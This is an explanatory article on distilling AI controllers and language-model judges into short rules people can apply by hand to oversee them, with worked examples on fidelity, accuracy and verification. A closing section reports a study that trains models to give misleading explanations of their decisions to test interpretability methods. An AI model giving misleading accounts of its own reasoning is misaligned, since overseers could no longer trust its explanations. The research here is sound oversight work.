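# Distilling AI decision policies into rules humans can execute under time pressure

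## What it means to turn a model's decisions into a rule a person can follow

Researchers can sometimes compress an AI system's decision policy into a checklist, a points score or a short decision tree that a person can apply without a computer. The idea goes back at least to 1995, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented a program that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs, to make the network comprehensible. A short rule might also help an overseer, the person responsible for noticing and correcting an AI system's bad decisions. Whether people oversee AI systems better with such a rule is still an open question, and the evidence comes from fields including machine learning, emergency medicine and the courts.

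Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, extracted a decision tree with three questions from a neural network with 784 inputs. The network classifies internet sessions by whether they pass through a virtual private network (VPN), which is an encrypted tunnel, and each input is one byte of the session. The tree's first question is whether byte 49 is at most 17. If it is, the next question is whether byte 43 is at most 1; if it is not, the next question is whether byte 47 is at most 251. These two answers determine the classification. The tree matched the network on every session in the test data, so a person who could see those three byte values could have reproduced the network's output by hand.

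### Policy, teacher, student

A policy specifies which action an AI system takes in each situation it may meet. The VPN network's policy maps a string of bytes to one of two labels. Distillation means training a simpler model, the student, to reproduce the decisions of a more complex one, the teacher. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic procedure, in which the researcher collects situations, records the teacher's action in each, and fits the student to those pairs. The student therefore learns the teacher's mistakes too. A distilled rule is a student meant for a person to apply.

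Two scores describe such a rule, and they are easy to confuse. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rule gives the same answer as the model. Accuracy is the share in which a rule or a model gives the right answer, whatever the other one says. Take n test cases, and write f(x) for the model's answer to case x, T(x) for the rule's answer and y for the truth. Then, following the formula in Bastani, Kim and Bastani's *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017):

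- fidelity = (number of cases where T(x) = f(x)) / n
- accuracy of the rule = (number of cases where T(x) = y) / n

Some researchers use an F1 score instead of the simple share of matching answers. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms and is harder to inflate when one of the two answers is rare.

A person following the rule can also make an execution error, which means applying it wrongly and getting an answer the rule does not give. The invented example below has ten loan applicants, a model, two short rules, and a clerk who applies rule B by hand.

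| Applicant | What happened | Model | Rule A | Rule B | Clerk using rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | default | default | default | default | default |
| 2 | default | default | default | default | default |
| 3 | default | repay | repay | default | repay |
| 4 | default | repay | repay | default | default |
| 5 | repay | repay | repay | repay | repay |
| 6 | repay | repay | repay | repay | repay |
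| 7 | repay | repay | default | repay | repay |
| 8 | repay | default | default | repay | repay |
| 9 | repay | default | default | repay | repay |
| 10 | repay | repay | repay | default | default |
| **Agrees with model** | | | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Right** | | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Rule A closely reproduces the decisions of a poor model and gets half the applicants wrong, while Rule B reproduces them badly but predicts much better. The clerk makes one execution error, on applicant 3, which happens to bring the clerk's decisions closer to the model's. Agreement with the model therefore can't be used to check whether someone is applying a rule correctly.

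When a decision has only two possible answers, a rule's fidelity (how often it agrees with the model) only loosely limits its accuracy (how often it is right). If fidelity is F and the model's accuracy is A, the rule's accuracy can lie anywhere between |F + A − 1| and 1 − |F − A|. For example, a rule that agrees 90% of the time with a model that is right 90% of the time can be right 80% to 100% of the time, depending on whether they disagree on cases the model got right or wrong. Careful studies therefore report both fidelity and accuracy. *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound*, in which the teachers are human examiners, scores each distilled tree against both the examiner's label and the tissue diagnosis.

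### The forms a rule can take

The simplest rule is a checklist, where a person counts how many conditions hold and acts if the count reaches a threshold. A points score gives the conditions different weights, in small whole numbers, and compares the total with a threshold. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, show how both can be derived from the same equation. Their worked example predicts credit-card default from three inputs, with exponents of 1.4 (credit utilization), −0.9 (months employed) and −0.4 (age). The sign of each exponent determines the direction of its condition, so the conditions are high utilization, short employment and low age. "High" and "low" mean above or below the median in the training data. To get the points, they ignore the signs, scale the exponents so that the largest becomes 5, and round the rest, which gives 5, 3 and 1.

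The checklist flags anyone who meets two conditions, and the points score flags anyone with 6 points or more. An older applicant with high utilization and a short employment record meets two conditions and has 8 points, so both rules flag that person. A young applicant with a short employment record and low utilization meets two conditions but has 4 points, so only the checklist flags that person.

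A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each path ends in a decision. A tree with n yes-or-no questions on every path has 2ⁿ endings, whereas a fast-and-frugal tree with n questions has only n + 1. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, define a fast-and-frugal tree by four properties: every question has an exit (an answer that leads straight to a decision), there are only a few questions (three is a common default), each attribute comes up once, and no question combines several attributes. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, describe one that doctors at a Michigan hospital use to decide whether a patient with chest pain belongs in the coronary care unit. The doctors check for a particular change in the electrocardiogram, then whether chest pain is the main complaint, then whether any of a few other factors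 is present. The tree replaced a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator.

Ordered instructions are a list that a person reads from the top. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the first line whose conditions a case meets gives the answer, and a default covers cases that match no line. Swapping two lines can therefore change the answer. For tasks with many moves, the instructions may instead give an action for each stage.

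Some short rules are readable but not executable. Lumadjeng and colleagues also reduce a 42-input lending model to one sentence, which predicts default when seven conditions hold, such as high interest received and low total payment. Anyone can understand the sentence, but it stands for a product of seven continuous quantities, and it leaves open what to do with an applicant who meets only four of the conditions. A person would need a calculator to get the rule's answer, whereas the checklist version of the same model, which flags an applicant who meets at least six of seven conditions, needs only a count.

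### How simple is simple enough

Simplicity is usually measured by the number of questions, leaves (the endings of a tree) or arithmetic operations, or by depth (the longest chain of questions). Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, relates these measures to what a person can do by calling a model "simulatable" if someone can take the inputs and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton separates the size of the whole model from the work needed for one case, because a case may use only part of the model. The VPN tree has three questions but uses two per session. A tree that *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distils from a grid controller has 100 leaves, and therefore 99 questions, but no case needs more than 18 of them.

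Kohler and colleagues rewrite each policy as a plain program with every step spelled out, then measure on a computer how many seconds the program takes to choose one action and how many bytes it occupies. One of their programs, a linear policy for driving a simulated car up a hill, needs six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons for every move. A processor does this almost instantly, but a person without a calculator would take far longer than they would to answer two yes-or-no questions. Running time on a computer is therefore a rough guide at best to how long a person would need to apply the policy in their head. The standard in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), a model small enough to fit on an index card, has a similar limit, because a card can hold a formula that nobody could work out at a bedside.

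Two rules with nearly the same fidelity can require very different amounts of work from the person applying them. The grid tree agrees with its controller's top choice in 78.3% of test states. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, which deals with a common form of heart failure, distils models of which patients benefit from a drug into trees only three questions deep, and these agree with their models in roughly 78% to 82% of cases. The tasks differ too much to say which tree is better.

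### Where the rule comes from

Three kinds of rule can look identical when written down but have different sources. A distilled rule comes from a model's decisions. A data-derived rule, such as the two-question bail score, comes from recorded outcomes with no model in between. An expert-written rule comes from practitioners' knowledge, such as a decision tree for sorting vehicles at military checkpoints that was based on interviews with soldiers.

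These categories overlap in practice. Mairhöfer and colleagues cover one technique that takes candidate rules from the branches of an existing model but selects them by how well they predict real outcomes. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a language model supplies the answers, but the cut-offs come from tests already part of the task.

What a result can show about a rule depends on where the rule came from. If nurses apply an expert-written tree quickly and correctly, that is good evidence that they could apply a distilled tree of the same shape, but no evidence that a tree of that shape could match a given AI system. If a rule derived from data predicts well, the task has a simple solution, but a complex model trained on the same task may have found a different solution.

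### Fallback, cross-check and audit

An overseer can use a short rule in three ways. In fallback use, the overseer applies the rule instead of the model, for instance when the model is unavailable or the overseer distrusts it. In cross-check use, the overseer applies the rule alongside the model and investigates disagreements. In audit use, the overseer reads the rule to judge whether the model should be trusted or deployed.

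The loan table shows why a rule that suits one use may be worthless for another. Rule B is the better fallback because it is right nine times in ten. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* likewise treats accuracy as the key measure when the extracted rule will replace the original, and notes that several researchers have found extracted rules that did better than their networks on new cases. Rule B is also the better cross-check. It differs from the model on five applicants, including all four that the model gets wrong. Rule A differs only on applicant 7, where the model is right. A perfectly faithful rule would be even less useful as a cross-check, because any disagreement would come from the clerk's mistake in applying it.

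For an audit, the ranking reverses because only rule A describes the model. Bastani and colleagues intend their extracted trees for this use, with the complex model staying in service while a data scientist inspects the tree for defects. The VPN tree worked well for this, exposing the network's reliance on how the data had been stored. Byte 49 held a protocol code in most of the VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the others, because the two sets of recordings had different headers.

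Four conditions decide whether a rule can do these jobs, and they matter to different degrees for each.

| Condition | Fallback | Cross-check | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short rule can match the model | Only if the model's decisions are worth copying | In part: too little agreement floods the overseer with alarms, total agreement gives none | Essential |
| People can run it in the time they have | Essential | Essential | Minor, since an auditor can take days |
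| Running or reading it exposes the model's errors | Not needed | Essential | Essential |
| It does not hide what matters | Essential where a rare case is costly | Essential, since rule and model can be wrong together | Essential |

The last row is the hardest to test. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that a student can reproduce a teacher's predictions while relying on different variables, so an auditor could misunderstand the model even when the student's fidelity score is high.

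### Why the clock matters

An overseer with an afternoon per case could study the model's reasoning each time, but a doctor in an emergency department or a soldier at a checkpoint has only minutes or seconds. Some software produces a separate explanation for every prediction, but, as Bastani and colleagues observe, someone must then validate each prediction individually. With a short rule, the person can learn it once in advance, under less pressure, then recall it or read it off a card.

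Longer rules take more time to follow and are easier to get wrong. If a person answers each question correctly 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, they will complete a three-question path without a mistake about 94% of the time, and an 18-question path about 70% of the time. These figures overstate the harm because some mistakes won't change the final answer, but people also make more mistakes when they hurry. Questions also differ in how long they take to answer. "Can this person walk?" can be answered at a glance, while a question about a blood test may take longer than the emergency allows, even in a short tree.

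## Replacing a neural-network controller with a decision tree

Each decision a controller makes helps determine the situation it faces next. If it steers a car badly for a moment, its next decision starts from the wrong place, whereas a lending model that misjudges one applicant can still judge the next one correctly. Anyone who replaces a neural-network controller with a decision tree therefore needs to know where the tree's decisions will lead, as well as how often they match the network's.

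Most of these networks are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward. A state is the set of numbers describing the situation at one moment, and an episode is a complete run, such as one game.

### Copying the teacher and correcting the copy

To distil a controller, the researcher records the teacher's actions over many episodes and fits a tree to them, as in the previous section. An algorithm builds the tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates states with different actions. The researcher then runs the tree in place of the neural network and measures how much reward it earns.

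All the examples come from the teacher's own runs. If the teacher keeps a car in the middle of its lane, the recordings contain almost no states in which the car is near the edge, so the tree has few examples of how to steer back. One small error moves the car toward the edge, where the tree's answers are little better than guesses and can push the car further out.

Suppose the tree errs in 1% of the states the teacher visits and an episode lasts 100 steps. If each error spoils only the step on which it happens, the tree loses one step per episode on average. If the tree can never recover from its first error, it loses about 37 steps per episode, because it has a 63% chance of erring at some point and then loses every later step too. As long as errors are rare, this worst-case loss grows roughly with the square of episode length.

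Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Applied to a tree, it works as follows:

1. Run the teacher and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs.
3. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the teacher which action it would have taken in each of those states.
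5. Add the new pairs to the old ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep the tree that performs best.

In step 4, the teacher labels states but controls nothing. If the tree drifts toward the edge of the lane, the next round of training includes the actions the teacher would take to steer back. The loss then grows in proportion to the episode's length instead of its square, provided the teacher could recover from any single mistake with little additional loss. The method suits a neural-network teacher because a network, unlike a person, can label a million states without fatigue.

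### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad, although some barely matter and others end the episode. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a version of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a wrong action costs more. It rests on an identity that expresses the tree's total shortfall as a sum of the costs of its individual decisions:

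J(π∗) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ) ]

- π∗ is the teacher's policy and π is the tree's.
- J is the total reward a policy earns in an episode, on average.
- sₜ is the state at step t, and π(sₜ) is the action the tree chooses there.
- V∗(s) is the average reward still to come if the teacher takes every decision from state s onward.
- Q∗(s, a) is the average reward still to come if the controller takes action a in state s and the teacher takes every decision after that.
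- Σₜ adds up the steps of an episode, and E averages over episodes in which the tree is in control.

The difference V∗ − Q∗ is therefore the average reward lost when the tree makes one decision and the teacher makes the rest. These losses add up to the whole shortfall because Q∗(sₜ, π(sₜ)) is the average of the reward at step t plus V∗(sₜ₊₁). Each term in the sum is then, on average, V∗(sₜ) − V∗(sₜ₊₁) minus that step's reward. When the terms are added, every V∗ except the first cancels, which leaves the teacher's average total reward from the start minus the tree's.

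The identity holds for any teacher, although the star often denotes the best possible policy. If the teacher is imperfect, the tree may choose a better action than the teacher would, which makes the corresponding term negative. A tree can therefore disagree with its teacher and outperform it.

A hypothetical example with two states shows how fidelity can mislead. At each step, a car meets either a clear road or an obstacle, and its action does not affect which it meets next.

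| | Clear road | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 90% | 10% |
| Teacher's action and its reward | Keep going, 10 | Brake, 10 |
| Other action and its reward | Brake, 9 | Keep going, −90 |
| Cost of disagreeing (V∗ − Q∗) | 1 | 100 |

Suppose the tree is so small that it has no questions and always gives the same action. An "always keep going" tree agrees with the teacher 90% of the time, and an "always brake" tree agrees 10% of the time. Over ten steps the teacher earns 100. The "always keep going" tree loses 10 × 0.1 × 100 = 100 and ends with 0, while the "always brake" tree loses 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9 and ends with 91, despite its much lower fidelity.

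Suppose a tree must choose one action for a set of driving examples, of which 90% show a clear road and are labelled "keep going" and 10% show an obstacle and are labelled "brake". An ordinary tree-fitting algorithm would choose "keep going" because most examples have that label. VIPER instead samples training examples in proportion to a weight for each state, V∗(s) minus the lowest Q∗ in that state, which is the reward lost by taking the worst action instead of the best. If that loss is 1 on a clear road and 100 at an obstacle, the clear-road examples have a combined weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the obstacle examples 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the algorithm chooses "brake". With more than two actions, the weighting is only approximate, because one disastrous action can give a state a high weight even if no plausible tree would choose that action. Researchers who write tips for human players also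 choose them by their effect on reward.

With trained controllers also, the copy that agrees more often with the original can perform worse. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled a network that lands a simulated spacecraft in the LunarLander game into a decision tree and a logistic regression, a formula that computes a weighted sum for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and the formula in 73.0%, but the tree earned only 45.6% of the network's reward while the formula earned 198.4%. The formula's higher reward also suggests that the network was a weak player. *ReShap* therefore treats reward as the main measure and fidelity, the rate of agreement with the network, as a secondary one.

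Perfect fidelity to the network can still be uninformative. In two Atari games, one training method produced a network that took the same action at every step, so a tree with a single leaf copies it exactly.

### A power-grid tree that outperformed its teacher

The grid controller from the previous section is the most promising of the 2026 cases for a human operator. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* uses a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. The controller relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment connects at the substations, and has 219 possible actions. The researchers recorded only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and fitted two students to the teacher's actions. The students were the 100-leaf tree and a random forest of 100 trees that vote, with a total of 190,628 nodes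 (questions and leaves).

The small tree matched the teacher's top choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the forest. A likely reason is that the researchers labelled each state with three actions drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could carry conflicting labels. The forest had enough capacity to fit some of that noise, while the small tree predicted the most common action.

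The tree's 78.3% is less impressive given how repetitive the task is. The largest leaf visible near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action, a reconfiguration of substation 8. If the test states follow the same pattern, no more than 10.4% of them fall outside that leaf. Always reconfiguring substation 8, without checking any conditions, would then match the teacher's top choice at least 68% of the time, more often than the forest does.

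The researchers then put each controller in charge of the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks.

| Controller | Average reward | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No action at all | 1,822 | 3 |
| Neural network (teacher) | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree earned 23% more than its teacher, and the larger forest did no better than the tree. The researchers attribute the students' advantage partly to the teacher's incomplete training. The teacher still sampled actions at random from its probabilities, whereas a tree always chooses the same action in the same state. Part of the improvement may therefore come from removing the randomness, and the researchers could also have removed it by making the network always take its top action. The tree was not safer in every respect, and in one episode that it completed,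 it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. It also relies mostly on how equipment is connected, while the network relies mostly on line loads, which matters to anyone reading the tree to learn about the network.

An operator could plausibly run this tree by hand in the time available, although the study tested it only in simulation. Each step lasts five minutes, which leaves about 16 seconds per question on the longest path of 18 questions, and most stressed states need only the first few. Many questions have the form "is this element connected to that busbar?", and a control-room screen could show the answer.

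### Trees that are short but too fast, or accurate but too large

Time is a much bigger obstacle in robotics and games. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. On simple tasks, the trees did about as well as the networks. In CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the tree averaged 488 points out of 500 and the network averaged 500. In Swimmer, where it controls a simulated swimming robot, both averaged 355.

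The controllers for two simulated walking robots were harder to copy. The tree scored 5,023 on HalfCheetah against the network's 8,898, which is 44% lower, and 1,815 on Walker2d against 3,917, which is 54% lower. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves is the cause. Both robots need six continuous joint forces at every step, and each leaf can give only one fixed combination, so even 1,024 leaves only coarsely approximate smooth movement.

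The study also tested how far trees can shrink. One of its pruning methods runs the tree, counts how often each question comes up, and removes the least-used ones in batches. After each batch, it runs the tree again and restores the questions if reward has fallen too far. The second run is necessary because some rarely used questions prevent disasters, like the one about the obstacle in the example above.

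In CartPole, this method reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. In a version of LunarLander, larger trees did not always earn more reward. The full tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the network's reward, a tree with 116 leaves earned 52%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. Rewards varied widely between episodes, so small differences between these trees mean little.

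A six-leaf tree fits on an index card, but a person could not use it to balance the pole in CartPole, which requires a decision every fiftieth of a second. HalfCheetah requires one every twentieth of a second. For these tasks, a short tree can help someone understand or check a controller, but a person could not use it to take over if the controller failed.

Drone controllers present the opposite difficulty. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied a simulated team of five drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. They distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 questions, at most 15 of which apply to any one decision. These trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. Fidelity rose steadily with depth:

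| Longest path | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 10 questions | 91.2% |
| 12 questions | 95.4% |
| 15 questions | 97.9% |
| 20 questions | 98.3% |

The last step brought only 0.4 percentage points of fidelity but increased the tree to about 4,200 questions.

Much of this fidelity came from the inputs. A tree of the same depth reached only 78.2% with the drones' 14 raw measurements. Farooq and Iqbal replaced these with 50 purpose-built features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the fraction of received messages that are identical. A computer calculates these features instantly, but a person would have to work them out before answering the tree's first question. An episode lasts up to 200 moves, so running all five trees by hand could take 15,000 comparisons (200 × 5 × 15), plus the input calculations.

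### Inspecting, verifying and executing

The drone trees are nevertheless useful, because a computer can verify them. Verification means proving that a model has a stated property, such as a collision probability of at most 1%, without relying on a sample of test runs. This is much easier for a tree than for a neural network, since a program can translate each path through the tree into a logical condition. Farooq and Iqbal built a mathematical model of the drones from the trees and used a checking program to test 18 properties. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties. One of the two that failed was a performance requirement that the drones find all three targets within the time limit in at least 50% of episodes. The calculated figure was 43.8%.

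A proof about the tree does not automatically hold for the network. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound: the network's probability of an accident is at most the tree's plus the number of steps multiplied by the share of disagreements. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 4.2, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound places no limit on the network's accident probability.

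They therefore also ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2%, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred when drones were close enough to risk colliding. As in the two-state example, where the disagreements occurred mattered more than how many there were.

VIPER, which had similar aims, produced a tree that provably never loses a toy version of Pong and another that provably keeps the pole stable in CartPole.

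A decision tree can be suitable for inspection, verification or execution by hand without being suitable for the other two. Inspection requires a tree small enough to read. Verification requires a form that a computer can analyze, but the tree can contain thousands of questions. A tree executed by hand can also be large, but each path must be short, and the person must be able to observe the inputs and finish in time.

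| Tree | Inspect the whole tree | Execute by hand in time |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 100 leaves | Yes, with some patience | Plausible, if a screen shows the inputs |
| CartPole, 6 leaves | Yes, at a glance | No, 50 decisions a second |
| HalfCheetah, up to 1,024 leaves | Hardly | No, 20 decisions a second |
| Drones, about 1,800 questions each | No | No, too many moves and calculated inputs |

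To help people audit the tree, Farooq and Iqbal extract fragments of 8 to 15 nodes around the leaves most prone to collisions. A person can read such a fragment but has to trust that a program chose the right one.

### Asking people to follow a distilled tree

A tree's size is only indirect evidence of what people can do with it. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) gave a distilled tree to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. The tree came from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player collects pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In each of four trials, participants saw a game state and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

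A worked example shows what following the tree involved. An image-processing network had already compressed the screen into 16 unnamed numerical features. The first test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. It is 8,493.874, so the next test is whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729. It is 530.9578, so the last test is whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. It is 5,753.206, so the tree gives action 7.

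Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this without knowing what feature 12 represents, whether a ghost is nearby, or why action 7 might be sensible. Qian and Zhao list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation of their method. The task therefore tests whether people can follow a three-question path, and success would be little evidence that they could spot a bad decision. The study also had no comparison group working with a different kind of model, so it can't support the claim that the tree improved people's understanding. People could follow the tree on paper but couldn't use it to play the game, because the game's controller acts about 15 times a second.

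*ReShap*, the follow-up by the same two researchers and a colleague, repeated the task with 50 participants and charts the answers and times for each question. Its four listed questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, as in the earlier tree, but the worked path through the new paper's own Ms. Pac-Man tree uses features 13, 7 and 11. Qian and colleagues also print their trees cut down to a depth of three but report the fidelity and reward of the full trees, so a reader who follows a printed tree is using a different rule from the one that was scored. For fallback use, researchers would need to measure the reward of the exact tree that people receive.

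### Why some policies have no small tree

The walking robots suggest that some policies may be impossible to compress into a small tree. The clearest example is parity, where a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its n yes-or-no features are true.

If a path through a tree ends before testing every feature, flipping an untested feature switches the correct answer between odd and even. When all combinations of features are equally likely, exactly half of the cases that reach that leaf are odd, so the leaf is right half the time whichever answer it gives. A perfect tree must therefore test all n features on every path, which takes 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,024 when n = 10. A tree that tests only nine of the ten features on every path has 512 leaves and is still right only half the time.

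Accepting less than perfect fidelity does little to shrink the tree. A tree's fidelity here is one half plus half the share of cases whose path tests every feature. To agree with the model 90% of the time, the tree must test every feature in 80% of cases, which takes at least 820 leaves when there are ten features.

Yet a person can carry out the same policy by counting how many of the ten features are true and checking whether the total is odd. The policy is simple, but a tree that tests one feature at a time is a poor way to express it. Similarly, the drone study's purpose-built features help because one well-chosen quantity can replace many separate questions. The lending checklist in the previous section, which flags an applicant who meets at least six of seven conditions, would also need 28 leaves as a tree. A large distilled tree is therefore weak evidence that no short rule exists.

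Theorists have generalized the parity argument using total influence, which is the number of features that would change the model's answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all cases. If the total influence is I, an exact tree needs at least 2ᴵ leaves. In parity, flipping any of the n features always changes the answer, so I = n and the tree needs at least 2ⁿ leaves. If the tree may disagree with the model in a share ε of cases, the exponent falls by at most 2nε. Some policies with low total influence still need large trees.

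Even when a small tree exists, an algorithm may not find it. In *Top-down Induction of Decision Trees*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2020) studied a natural method that repeatedly splits on the most influential feature and stops once the tree's error is at most ε. They prove that if the smallest exact tree has s leaves, this method produces a tree with at most s^O(log(s/ε) · log(1/ε)) leaves, where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. They also construct cases in which the method needs roughly s^(log s) leaves, far more than s.

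These results assume that every combination of yes-or-no features is equally likely, which is rarely true for a working controller. In the grid controller's case, certain kinds of state occurred repeatedly, and the controller relied heavily on two of its 219 actions. A tree can do well there by handling the common states correctly, however complicated the policy is elsewhere, as long as mistakes in the rare states don't cause serious harm.

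### The argument that good simple models are common

Cynthia Rudin and her collaborators argue that many real problems have simple models that perform about as well as complex ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) uses the term "Rashomon set" for all models of a given type whose error is close to the lowest achievable. If this set makes up a large fraction of all models of that type, it probably includes some simple ones.

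Suppose 1% of the models in a class are nearly optimal, and the class contains 500 simple models scattered through it as if at random. The chance that none of the 500 is nearly optimal is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin, 2023) gives a reason why there are often many nearly optimal models. When outcomes depend partly on chance, as with loan defaults or reoffending, no model can predict them well, and many different models are about equally good.

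The argument's weak point is its assumption that simple models are scattered at random. For parity, every tree that stops before checking all the inputs is equally bad, so however many small trees there are, none is good. The argument also comes mainly from prediction problems with noisy outcomes. A walking robot in a simulator faces little noise of that kind, and its errors can accumulate.

The two bodies of theory are compatible because the bounds on tree size concern fidelity to one particular model, while Rudin and her collaborators are concerned with performance. A simple model can perform well while disagreeing with the complex one in many cases. The grid tree, for example, differs from its teacher's top choice in more than a fifth of test states but keeps the grid running longer than its teacher does. HalfCheetah's poor result shows that a tree of up to 1,024 leaves failed to copy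 one network. It doesn't show whether some other simple controller could make the robot run well.

A researcher who needs only a fallback can skip the network and search directly for a short rule that earns a high reward, but auditing the network still requires a close copy of it.

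## Recovering a decision rule from a language model

The controllers in the previous section worked from a fixed list of numbers, so each question in a distilled tree could test one of them. A language model works from text, so the researcher first has to find the features that a checklist should test. Unlike those controllers, a language model can also describe its own reasoning, but the description may be wrong.

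### Finding the questions in open text

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules from two language models that label requests as harmful or harmless. One such filter wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish before cooking them. The cause could have been the words "cut off", a general sensitivity to violence, or a failure to notice the kitchen setting, and each would lead to a different rule. The researchers' program looks for the cause in four steps:

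1. A second language model proposes concepts for and against the filter's decision, such as "distressing imagery" and "culinary context".
2. A standard tool varies the words in the request to find which ones most affect the filter's answer.
3. A language model discards any concept that those words do not support.
4. The program merges similar concepts from many requests into general rules, which have the form "harmful if X, despite Y".

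The rules agreed with the filters in 57% to 98% of cases, depending on the filter and the collection of requests. The 98% came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where always answering "harmful" would probably do almost as well. XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, is a harder test. The rules agreed with the two filters in 74% and 60% of cases there.

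The researchers also asked 18 colleagues to predict a filter's decisions on ten XSTest requests. Those given the new rules were right 60% of the time, and those given rules from an older, word-based method were right 58% of the time. The difference was not significant. The study had no group without rules, so it can't show whether either set helped. The new rules matched the filters only 60% to 74% of the time, so even someone who applied them perfectly could expect to score only in that range.

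Randomness also limits how closely a rule can match a language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and different explanations when it processes the same input twice. If a filter answers "harmful" to a certain request in 80% of runs, the best fixed rule will match it on that request only 80% of the time.

### Planting a known rule and trying to recover it

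Nobody knows the true rule of an ordinary language model, so researchers cannot check a recovered rule against it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning (further training) 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to follow randomly drawn decision trees. Each input describes a case in ten named fields, five with two possible values and five numerical. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given details such as its brand, price and condition. In the others, it chooses films or decides whether to violate a policy, given facts such as whether logging is on. The researchers kept only models that gave their tree's answer in more than 95% of validation cases.

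Within each planted tree, every path has the same number of questions. That number ranges from one to four across trees, so the largest trees have 15 questions and 16 endings.

The investigators in this experiment were also language models. GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the fine-tuned model's answers, usually along with the output of one additional method, and wrote a rule in plain language. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new cases. A rule therefore scored well only if a reader who had never seen the examples could follow it.

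Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to give truthful explanations and a third to give misleading ones, and gave the rest no training in explanation. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a model's decisions, averaged over all tree sizes. Most margins of error are about two percentage points.

| Method | Information besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Truthful | Misleading |
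|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Elicited explanation | The model's continuation after its answer and "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | How sensitive the answer is to each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | Each field's contribution to the answer, traced back through the network | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | Words the network favors at each intermediate layer | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
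| Token similarity | Vocabulary closest to the network's internal state | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal features with automatic descriptions | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | A graph of features linking input to answer | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Tree vote (no language model) | The knowledge that the rule is a tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Nearest neighbor (no language model) | None | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.0% |

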